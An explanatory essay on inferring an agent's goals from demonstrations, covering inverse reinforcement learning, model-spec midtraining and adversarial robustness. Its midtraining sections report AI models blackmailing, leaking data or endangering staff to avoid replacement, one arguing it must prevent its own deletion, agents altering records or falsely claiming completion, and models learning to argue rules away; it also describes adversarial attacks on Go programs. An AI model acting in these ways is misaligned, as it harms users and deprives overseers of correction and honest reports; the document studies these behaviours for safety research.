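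- **Keep the data intact:** 1 point for each step completed with every table intact.
- **Leave damage to a person:** the same points as for keeping the data intact, minus 20 if the agent does anything further to a damaged database without a person's approval.

A flawless run earns 20 points under each goal, and no run can earn more. An agent that slips in 1% of steps falls short of 20, because a step with a slip doesn't count as completed. Its average shortfall depends on the goal and on what it does in M:

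| Goal | Press on | Restore a backup | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the steps | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.06 |
| Keep the data intact | 1.97 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| Leave damage to a person | 5.61 | 3.84 | 1.97 |

An agent that planned for "finish the steps" would continue, one that planned for "keep the data intact" would restore a backup, and one that planned for "leave damage to a person" would stop. The recordings support all three goals equally well.

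Many other reward functions also fit the demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behavior optimal, including the demonstrator's.

### What the demonstrations rule out

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible with unlimited data. Suppose the expert acts optimally and takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A reward function R then fits the recordings if one can give each state s a value Ψ(s) such that

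E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every action a,

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. In the states that the expert visits, the two sides must be equal for the expert's actions and for no others. In any other state, they must be equal for at least one action, but it can be any action. In M, it could be any of the three options.

The recordings constrain the reward in M only by implying that the expert has no reason to go there. If restoring a backup earned 100 points and breaking a table carried no penalty, experts would break tables in order to restore them, which they never did. But a 200-point penalty for breaking a table would remove that incentive, so the recordings can't rule out the 100-point reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe the reward in unvisited states as effectively unconstrained.

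*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) defines a reward as compatible if the expert's actions are optimal in the states the expert visits. The definition places no requirement on other states, on the grounds that a policy that copies the expert in the visited ones will never reach them, but the migration agent reaches them in 18% of its runs.

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the goal than one who never does. Under a common model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so even bad actions occur occasionally and the recordings eventually include every reachable state. If such an expert restored a backup nine times as often as pressing on, the learner could infer that restoring was worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more points on a scale set by how erratic the expert is. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited recordings of this kind narrow the possible goals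 to those with the same best policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

Those differences can matter if the environment changes. Suppose that retrying a failed command works half the time. A retry is then worth 1 point on average under a goal that gives 2 points for success and none for failure, and also under a goal that gives 2 points for failure and none for success, so no behavior in this environment distinguishes the two goals. After an upgrade that makes every retry work, a retry is worth 2 points under the first goal and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the effects of actions change, the learned reward can take essentially any value. This result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

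In a 2022 experiment, researchers found the same ambiguity in an agent trained by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. The agent had been correctly rewarded for getting the coin, but running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. Researchers have since studied how to choose such variations so that as few demonstrations as possible are needed to identify the intended goal.

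### Evidence that separates the goals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, for experts who vary their actions somewhat. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments:

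1. Ask the expert for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until there is a usable estimate of the reward.
2. Calculate which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect what to do in the available environments.
3. Ask for demonstrations there, update the estimate and repeat.

The loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner is given how erratic the expert is.

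In this theory, a new starting state counts as a new environment, so the company could ask an expert to begin a migration with a table already broken. If the expert restored it, only "keep the data intact" would fit out of the three goals. The agent could then work out that it should restore at any step, even after seeing this at only one. Behavior cloning with a separate rule for each step would need an example at every step. Inferring the behavior from fewer examples depends on having the right goal on the list. One demonstration at step 5 couldn't distinguish "keep the data intact" from an unlisted goal that requires restoring at step 5 but stopping at step 15.

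Imperfect experts can provide evidence without a new environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume that someone can say how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. A new demonstrator rules out some rewards if

ε′ < α/n,

where ε′ is the largest shortfall the demonstrator could have, α is the share of time spent on combinations of state and action that are missing from earlier recordings, and n is the number of combinations already recorded. (The rewards for all combinations add up to 1.)

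For example, a goal might give equal credit for each of the 20 recorded migration actions and none for anything else. It would fit the flawless runs perfectly. Under this goal, a junior administrator who spends 5% of the time breaking and restoring tables would fall short by 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If the company knows that the administrator's true shortfall is at most 0.001, the goal must be wrong. But if the company overrates the administrator, it could rule out the true goal as well.

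People can also compare short excerpts from runs. An excerpt can begin in M, so a reviewer can say whether restoring a table looked better than continuing without it. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that reviewers' mistakes follow a particular pattern in which they are more frequent on close calls.

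### Playing against a class of goals

If no further evidence is available, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the remaining goals. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing rules into three groups. The first picks any remaining goal, which may not be the right one. The second minimizes the worst shortfall over all the remaining goals, and the third minimizes the average shortfall.

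With equal weights on the three migration goals, restoring has the smallest average shortfall, at 1.48, compared with 2.00 for stopping and 2.63 for pressing on. But equal weights can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli show that this happens when every reward function with values between −1 and 1 gets the same weight. They propose weights that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the average reward, so the agent can simply plan for that average.

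The worst-case approach leads to a game between the learner and a critic. The learner chooses a policy π, and the critic chooses the reward function f, from a class F, that makes the learner look worst compared with the expert:

min over π of max over f in F of [J_f(expert) − J_f(π)].

J_f is the expected total reward under f. If the true reward is in F, the learner falls short of the expert by at most the value of this expression, even if the learner isn't told which reward is the true one.

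Suppose F contains only "finish the steps" and "keep the data intact". Restoring then has a worst shortfall of 0.40, compared with 1.97 for pressing on and 2.06 for stopping, so the learner should restore. Adding "leave damage to a person" to F raises restoring's worst shortfall to 3.84, and the learner should then stop. The choice of F therefore determines what the agent does in M, and the demonstrations can't show whether F should include the third goal.

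### Practice instead of expert labels

The critic needs to know how the learner's policy performs, so the learner has to run it, mistakes included. Swamy's thesis, which brings together work published since 2021, compares this game with behavior cloning and DAgger. Here ε is the error per step that remains after training, which each method measures differently:

| Method | Learner acts in the environment | Expert answers questions | Loss is at most of order |
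|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | No | εH² |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | εuH |
| Game over rewards | Yes | No | εH |

The game seems to combine the best guarantee with the lowest demand on the expert, but a small ε can be hard to achieve. If the learner can't recover from a single mistake, the critic penalizes every remaining step of the run. The longer the run, the rarer such mistakes must be to keep ε small.

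Swamy argues that interaction is necessary because testing a policy on recorded states cannot reveal whether it recovers from mistakes. Interaction is also enough to prevent errors from compounding if some policy performs about as well as the expert and can recover from the mistakes that the best available learner makes relative to it. That policy need not be the expert's own, so the learner can still find a good response to a broken table even if the expert has never seen one and would handle it badly.

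This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result on log loss, which assumes the learner can copy the expert exactly. Swamy mostly studies learners that, like the migration agent, cannot do this.

The main drawback of the game is how much the learner has to explore. If each of 20 steps offers three choices and only one sequence earns a reward, the learner may have to search 3.5 billion sequences, and the critic can change which sequence earns the reward after each search. Swamy proved that inverse reinforcement learning can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. Starting the learner in states from the expert's recordings avoids this, because the learner then has to search only for good actions near the expert's path. The number of trials per round of training then grows only as a power of H.

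One version trains the last step first and works backward, so that each choice takes the learner's own later behavior into account. Swamy gives an example with three parallel lanes, where the expert stays in the middle and only the bottom lane is bad. If the learner sometimes drifts down a lane at the second step, a learner trained by behavior cloning would still start in the middle, as the expert did, and the drift would take it to the bottom. A learner that tries each first move and then follows its actual policy would find that moving up first is safer, because the drift would only take it back to the middle.

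A learner trained from the expert's states may do well there but rarely reach them by itself, and in the worst case its loss again grows with the square of H. The FILTER algorithm therefore mixes starts from recorded states with ordinary starts. Swamy tested it on simulated movement and maze tasks. In the movement tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, which never happened in the demonstrations. FILTER did better than both behavior cloning and the same method without resets on four of the five tasks.

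A recorded state can also be a bad place to practice if the learner can't do what the expert did next. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there. They proved that a learner can avoid compounding errors without matching the expert exactly, as long as its available policies include good enough improvements at the expert's states, whichever reward the critic picks. They also proved that starting practice from a wider range of states helps, ideally states that the learner's best available policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of less skilled work may cover similar states.

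The migration agent's best available policy restores a backup after each mistake, so it visits M regularly. Some of the agent's practice runs should therefore start with a broken table.

More demonstrations can't remove the effect of the agent's own limitations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe a method that knows how the environment works and compares every available policy with the recordings. With high probability, its loss is at most

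3/(1 − γ) × (distance from the expert to the closest available policy) + a term that shrinks as 1/√N,

where N is the amount of expert data, and the distance adds up the differences in how often the two policies take each action in each state. If the closest policy behaves differently in 1% of steps, the distance is 0.02. With γ at 0.95, which corresponds to runs of about 20 steps, the first part of the bound is 1.2 however many demonstrations the company records.

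### Planning a way back with SAILOR

Starting a robot halfway through a task is easy in a simulator and often impossible in a workshop. A learner can instead build a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions, and practice inside it. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), Jain, Mohta and colleagues combine a world model with a reward model that scores how closely a situation resembles the expert's recordings. Their system, SAILOR, uses both while the robot is working:

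1. A policy trained by behavior cloning proposes the next eight actions.
2. The planner generates 256 random variations on this plan.
3. The world model predicts where each variation would lead.
4. The reward model scores the predicted situations, and another network estimates what would follow after the eighth action.
5. The planner generates new variations around the best ones, repeating this several times.
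6. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happened and plans again.

SAILOR trains on expert demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, but no human corrections. About a fifth of the practice uses the original policy, so that the models learn what its mistakes look like. The robot then practices with the planner, and the original policy periodically learns to copy the planner's corrections.

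Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks from three collections, including opening a door, stacking blocks and using a tool to push a cube. On all 12 tasks, and with every number of demonstrations they tried, SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations. When they then gave the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations, its performance leveled off after about 100 and still had not matched SAILOR's at 200.

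SAILOR had an advantage in this comparison because it practiced and the diffusion policy did not. A fairer comparison is with a method that also practiced, using a learned reward to adjust the diffusion policy directly, without a world model. That method did not match SAILOR even with five times as much practice. SAILOR did worse when any one of three things was removed: the early practice with the original policy, the expert data from the world model's training, or the copying of corrections.

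To examine recovery, Jain and colleagues let the original policy fail, rewound the run to a point where failure was not yet certain, and switched to SAILOR. In their examples, the reward model's scores fell when the original policy made subtle errors, such as narrowly missing a hook after a good grasp, and SAILOR then completed the task.

A planner can also exploit flaws in a learned reward by finding plans that score well but work badly. Jain and colleagues checked for this by letting the planner consider up to eight times as many variations as in training, and found no drop in success. But success in these tasks always meant reaching the expert's outcome, so the test could not reveal cases where that outcome is the wrong goal.

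In a migration, a similar reward model would favor familiar states, as Yue and colleagues' method does. The planner would restore a table even if the owner had deleted it on purpose, and it would avoid stopping to report even when the agent couldn't safely make the repair itself.

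## Training on written principles as well as examples

The flawless migrations fit "finish the steps" just as well as "keep the data intact", so more evidence about the goal is needed, and with a language model the company can provide it in words. A *model spec* is a developer's document stating how its model should behave and why. Developers usually teach a spec by fine-tuning the model on conversations that comply with it, so the reasons must be inferred from the examples. In 2026, several groups tested whether also training on the reasons would determine the model's behavior in cases that the examples leave ambiguous.

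### Model spec midtraining

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text, a stage called *pretraining*, and later learns from example conversations how to behave as an assistant. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between the two:

1. Write a spec that gives the reasons for the intended behavior.
2. Have a language model write many documents that discuss the spec, such as memos, research reports and blog posts.
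3. Train the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.
4. Fine-tune it on example conversations that comply with the spec.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B first trained on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed the preferences. Afterward, the first copy tended to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the documents must account for the difference. The conversations mattered too, because models that trained only on the documents expressed the values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI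 models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preference as a result of the value, not just mention the two together.

Li and colleagues then turned to *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In these tests, the model manages a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It has an opportunity to prevent this, for example by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The example conversations were single exchanges without any tools, so they looked nothing like the tests. The spec discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. These are the average rates of harmful behavior for two Qwen models:

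| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then the examples | 5% | 7% |

In a comment on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explained that for these tests they had applied the documents to models already trained as assistants. The results therefore don't test the method's usual order of stages.

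The documents also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 80,000 examples, it came close to zero harmful behavior without the documents, as long as the examples included written reasoning. Either the documents add little after that much training, or the test had become too easy to measure what they add.

### Rules, reasons and more detailed rules

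Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with both background values and explicit rules. The argument for judgment is that a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. The argument for rules is that values may be too vague to constrain behavior in such cases, while more detailed rules would cover more of them.

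Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added reasons, and one added detailed subrules about as long in total as the reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the reasons worked better against what they call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify harm. With Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. With Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. In one form of policy misuse, the model argued that its rules required it to prevent its own deletion because deletion would be irreversible. A migration agent with a rule against irreversible actions could make a similar mistake by refusing to restore a backup because restoring overwrites the damaged table.

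A later comparison found no such benefit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third used one of the rules, loyalty to America, to justify the others. The three models behaved much alike. But the reasons were odd. For example, the third version justified the rule against helping people cause serious harm by the need for the world to trust American AI. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each version. Their result suggests that including a reason isn't enough to help, but leaves open whether a good reason would.

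### Falling back on pretraining habits

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may fall back on habits from pretraining when its training examples don't cover a situation. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. The tests required them to act through tools, but nearly all their safety training had consisted of chat conversations without tools. On this account, the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The same mechanism could help the migration agent if it had absorbed advice to restore from backups.

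Two of their findings support this explanation. In a test that involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. However, the stories could have had this effect even if the original problem had another cause.

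An earlier experiment fits the explanation less well. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. They then trained both copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. If a model in an unfamiliar situation simply did what it had read that AIs do, the second copy should have behaved much worse. It did on questions close to the documents, but in most of the chat tests the two copies scored about the same, and their average scores as agents did not differ significantly. The first copy did better, however, on the blackmail test.

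Kutasov and colleagues also examined why correct examples alone were not enough. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that turned down the harmful option. This helped only a little. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model still turned down the harmful option in every example, but now it also discussed its values. The following rates for Claude Sonnet 4 are averages over three tests, which offered the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

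| Additional training | Harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas with correct actions, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas with correct actions and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

Dataset size does not explain the difference between training on correct actions and training on ethical reasoning, because the difference was similar when every dataset contained 8,000 conversations.

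In the advice dataset, a user faces an ethical problem and asks the model for help, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. To make each example, Claude wrote and revised a scenario based on one section of Anthropic's constitution, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer with that section in view. Skipping the scenario revision made almost no difference, but skipping the rewrite of the answer removed most of the benefit. The model evidently learned much more from carefully reasoned advice than from merely acceptable advice.

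Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated assessment that did not resemble the training data. The model trained on advice got the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behavior, ahead of models trained on the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar dilemmas before its release and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from those dilemmas. So a developer who trains on cases that resemble a test can no longer use that test to judge behavior in other situations.

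In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from constitution documents also persisted through further reinforcement learning, although that training also rewarded harmless behavior.

The evidence has clear limits. Anthropic developed the training methods, wrote many of the tests and ran them on its own models. The main tests are constructed dilemmas with an obviously wrong option, and the model starts each one having done nothing wrong. The migration agent, however, has already broken a table and must choose among responses that can all look reasonable, so a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer in a test might still hide a deleted table.

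Later observations suggest this concern is real. After its models improved on the blackmail tests, Anthropic looked for failures in a wider range of simulated workplaces and described agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks.

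### Replications and stress tests

Other groups have reproduced part of these results. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that displayed the desired traits improved scores on all four of the team's alignment tests, and that training on documents improved scores on most of them. The documents were harder to get right, and for weeks they produced no benefit and often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

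Good examples can also teach the wrong lesson when there are too many of one kind. The team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, but it began asking for clarification even of "What is 1+1?".

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked the Qwen results directly. When they tested the published models, they measured 3% harmful behavior for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after training on both documents and examples, close to the original figures. The cheese result was less consistent. Let T be how often a model expresses the value in question. The documents change what a model learns from the examples if

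[T(documents and examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)] > 0.

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of the documents alone. Baines and colleagues calculated this difference for six models and two values. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. With Llama, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and trained each version only once, so the details may not be reliable.

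They also built a test in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading ships. One model trained on documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another trained on documents describing dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model maximized profit 92% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favored the opposite approach reduced these figures to 13% and 46%. The charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

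The documents gave more protection in the Qwen tests. When 2% of the examples violated the spec, the rate of harmful behavior rose from 6% to 31% for the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents. It was 65% for a version that had not trained on them.

The experiment most relevant to off-path states tested rules that no example demonstrates. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two omitted clauses in 19% of cases without training on documents that described them and in 53% with it. A smaller model improved from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described these clauses only in general terms, without worked cases.

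Examples can even weaken a rule that they leave out. In another experiment, the models learned an invented programming language from documents. The largest model used four of the language's unusual features in 75% of the test problems designed for them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that never used those features, it used them in only 50%. Perhaps the model learned from their absence that correct programs don't use them. If so, training an agent on many flawless migrations could likewise teach it not to restore backups, even if it had read about restoring them.

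Later training can also erase the effect of the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. jbostock, in *scimt-dispatch-models-v1*, used the same invented shipping world to train two models on different documents and then on the same 2,048 ambiguous examples, repeated up to 32 times. The difference between the models came and went during training and was gone by the end. Both models ended up following the charter in about 75% of conflicts when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and in about 55% when it adjusted all of the models' weights at a lower learning rate. The training procedure therefore affected what the models did in cases the examples left open, even though the examples were the same.

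The hardest test is training that rewards a model for breaking its rules. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the models that had learned the rules answered 60% of such requests harmfully, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the two rates were about the same. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the rules began by arguing that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. Teaching a model its rules did not stop it from learning to break them, and may have taught it which rules it had to argue around. However, the setup was artificial and used one fairly small model, and Baines and colleagues note that leading companies may have better methods than the public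 ones.

### What a short principle would settle

Suppose the company trains its migration agent on documents that explain the principle "repair what you broke, report what you cannot explain". If the agent follows it, it restores a backup after each of its own slips and loses 0.20 per run on average, which solves the original problem. Only one of the 3.5 billion policies that fit the demonstrations restores at every step, and the company could pick it out without writing down a table of losses.

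The principle works because restoring happens to cause little loss. If each restore led to a loss of 5 instead of 1, always restoring would lose 1.00 per run, compared with 0.55 for stopping to report. An agent that had learned only the principle would keep restoring, but one that had also learned the reason for it, such as "a quick repair does less harm than an interruption", might notice that the reason no longer applied. Reasons should help most in this kind of case, but none of these experiments tested it.

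When a table is missing, it is unclear how likely an explanation must be before the agent should count it as one. With ten steps left, reporting the missing table loses 3, and restoring it loses 10 − 9p on average, where p is the probability that the agent deleted it by mistake. If p is 0.91, an agent that insists on certainty will report the table and lose 3, when restoring it would lose only about 1.8 on average. If p is 0.55, an agent that accepts the likelier explanation will restore the table and lose about 5 on average, when reporting it would lose 3. The company could write a threshold into the spec, but the right threshold depends on the losses. If the agent is nearly sure that the owner deleted the table on purpose, the best choice is to continue with the task, but neither half of the principle covers that case.

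A hostile colleague could also exploit the principle to stop any migration by making one change that the agent couldn't explain. A well-meant repair can cause harm too. The agent that deleted a user's whole profile in August 2026 was trying to repair its own mistake. A better principle would also require the agent to check what a repair might destroy and to report successful repairs.

Finally, the agent has to follow the principle in a state that its examples never show. Suppose, for illustration, that the shipping results carried over, so that the agent always restored in 53% of damaged runs and always pressed on in the rest. Its average loss would be about 1.03, compared with 1.63 if it restored in only 19% of damaged runs. Staged demonstrations of a restore would probably work better, since the models in the shipping experiment fully learned the clauses that the examples demonstrated,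 with or without the documents. The company would then need the documents mainly for kinds of damage that nobody had thought to stage.

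## Worst-case robustness

An agent that follows "repair what you broke, report what you cannot explain" still has to judge how likely each explanation of a missing table is. Worst-case methods don't require this judgment. The designer lists the disturbances that could occur, without assigning them probabilities, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the list. The list, called the *uncertainty set*, can hold separate events, such as a slip and a deliberate deletion, or a range of numbers, such as every slip rate from 0 to 5%.

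### Planning with unknown probabilities

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a task with states, actions and known probabilities for where each action leads. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the known probabilities with a set of possible ones. Let V(s) be the lowest expected loss that a policy can guarantee from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′) V(s′)],

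where c(s, a) is the immediate loss from action a, U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for that action, and P(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. In words, the agent picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful probabilities in the set, and the agent chooses with that reply in mind. The calculation starts at the last step and works backward. The opponent can choose again at every step, so the result may be too pessimistic if the real probabilities are unknown but fixed.

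Suppose the company doesn't know the migration agent's slip rate. If it allows for any rate up to 5%, the worst case is 5% throughout, and the agent should restore a backup after each slip, as before. If the set extends to 20%, it should stop after an early slip instead:

| Policy | Average loss if the slip rate is 1% | Average loss if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always restore | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| Stop after a slip in the first nine steps, restore after later ones | 0.36 | 2.89 |

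The second policy has the better guarantee, but it costs the company 0.16 more per run if the agent actually slips only 1% of the time.

Recorded data can sometimes supply the range of probabilities that a worst-case method considers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) studies what would have happened in a process under different actions. It uses a range for each probability instead of a single value, and looks for policies with the best worst-case reward over those ranges. But in a state that no recording visits, the recordings alone don't constrain the probabilities, so the designer has to get the range from somewhere else.

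### The missing table without a belief

The missing table needs no probabilities at all. With ten steps left, the uncertainty set contains two causes:

| Action | Loss after a slip | Loss after a deliberate deletion | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the table | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop and report | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Press on | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Reporting has the smallest worst-case loss. Choosing at random between restoring the table and pressing on doesn't beat it. The best such mixture restores the table 53% of the time and loses 5.26 on average under either cause. With only two steps left, pressing on can lose at most 2, so it then has the smallest worst-case loss.

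Keeping the guarantee increases the average loss if the agent has good evidence about the cause. At p = 0.91, where p is the probability that the agent slipped, restoring loses about 1.8 on average and reporting loses 3. An agent that reports to keep the guarantee therefore loses about 1.2 more on average each time a table goes missing.

A compromise is to trust the estimate partly. Suppose the engineers put p at 0.91 but allow a 10% chance that this estimate is worthless, in which case they assume the worst. Restoring then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 10, or about 2.6, which is still better than reporting. Once they allow more than about a 14% chance, reporting is better, as it is when they know nothing about p.

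The tremble approach weights each rare event by its probability, then takes the limit as that probability goes to zero. The resulting choice depends on the ratio of slips to deletions, whereas the worst-case agent doesn't use these rates and reports regardless of their ratio.

The two approaches also differ on what to do before anything goes wrong. Suppose the agent can keep a detailed log of who deletes what. The log would always reveal why a table went missing, but it slows the migration and adds a loss of 0.5 to every run. It reduces the worst loss from a missing table from 3 to 1.5, so a worst-case agent always keeps it. If a table goes missing in one run in 100, the log saves at most 0.03 per run on average, and this saving goes to zero as the probability shrinks. Trembles can determine what to do in M, but in the limit they never justify a precaution that adds loss on the demonstrated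 path.

### Training against an adversary

Listing every disturbance is possible with two causes and hopeless with all the commands a hostile colleague might issue. *Adversarial training* uses a second learner to look for the harmful ones. It aims for the policy π that solves

min over π of max over δ in U of L(π, δ),

where L(π, δ) is the policy's expected loss when the adversary follows strategy δ. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine rounds of it on KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level:

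1. Start with the program and with an adversary that already beats it.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the program, with 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget ordinary Go.
3. Stop when the program's results against the adversary no longer improve.
4. Freeze the program and train the adversary against it, learning only from the adversary's own moves.
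5. Stop when the adversary wins most games or the computing budget runs out, then return to step 2.
6. At the end, train a fresh adversary that took no part in the loop and test the program against it.

The last step matters most because a real attacker will also be new and may use a strategy the loop didn't find. The maximum in the formula covers every strategy in the set, including those the loop missed.

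Some methods train without an adversary. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) trains an extra network to estimate how badly the worst attack could turn out. An ordinary learning agent estimates a state's value from its best available action, whereas this network uses the worst action that an attacker could trick the agent into choosing.

### Go programs and unfamiliar positions

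Go is a good test of worst-case robustness because the rules are fixed, an attacker can make only legal moves, and Go programs are far stronger than people. They learn by *self-play*, or playing against copies of themselves, so they train mostly on positions that arise in those games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that steers KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group because KataGo doesn't defend it in time. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several other leading programs.

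KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks, the program from their own nine-round loop, and a new program with a different kind of neural network. All of them resisted the original adversary well, so the researchers trained new ones. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same project, adds a result for one of these adversaries against a program that searches more deeply. *Visits* measure how much the program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play:

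| Defense | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, last adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
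| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network (a vision transformer) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack doesn't involve a ring of stones, so this was a new weakness. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

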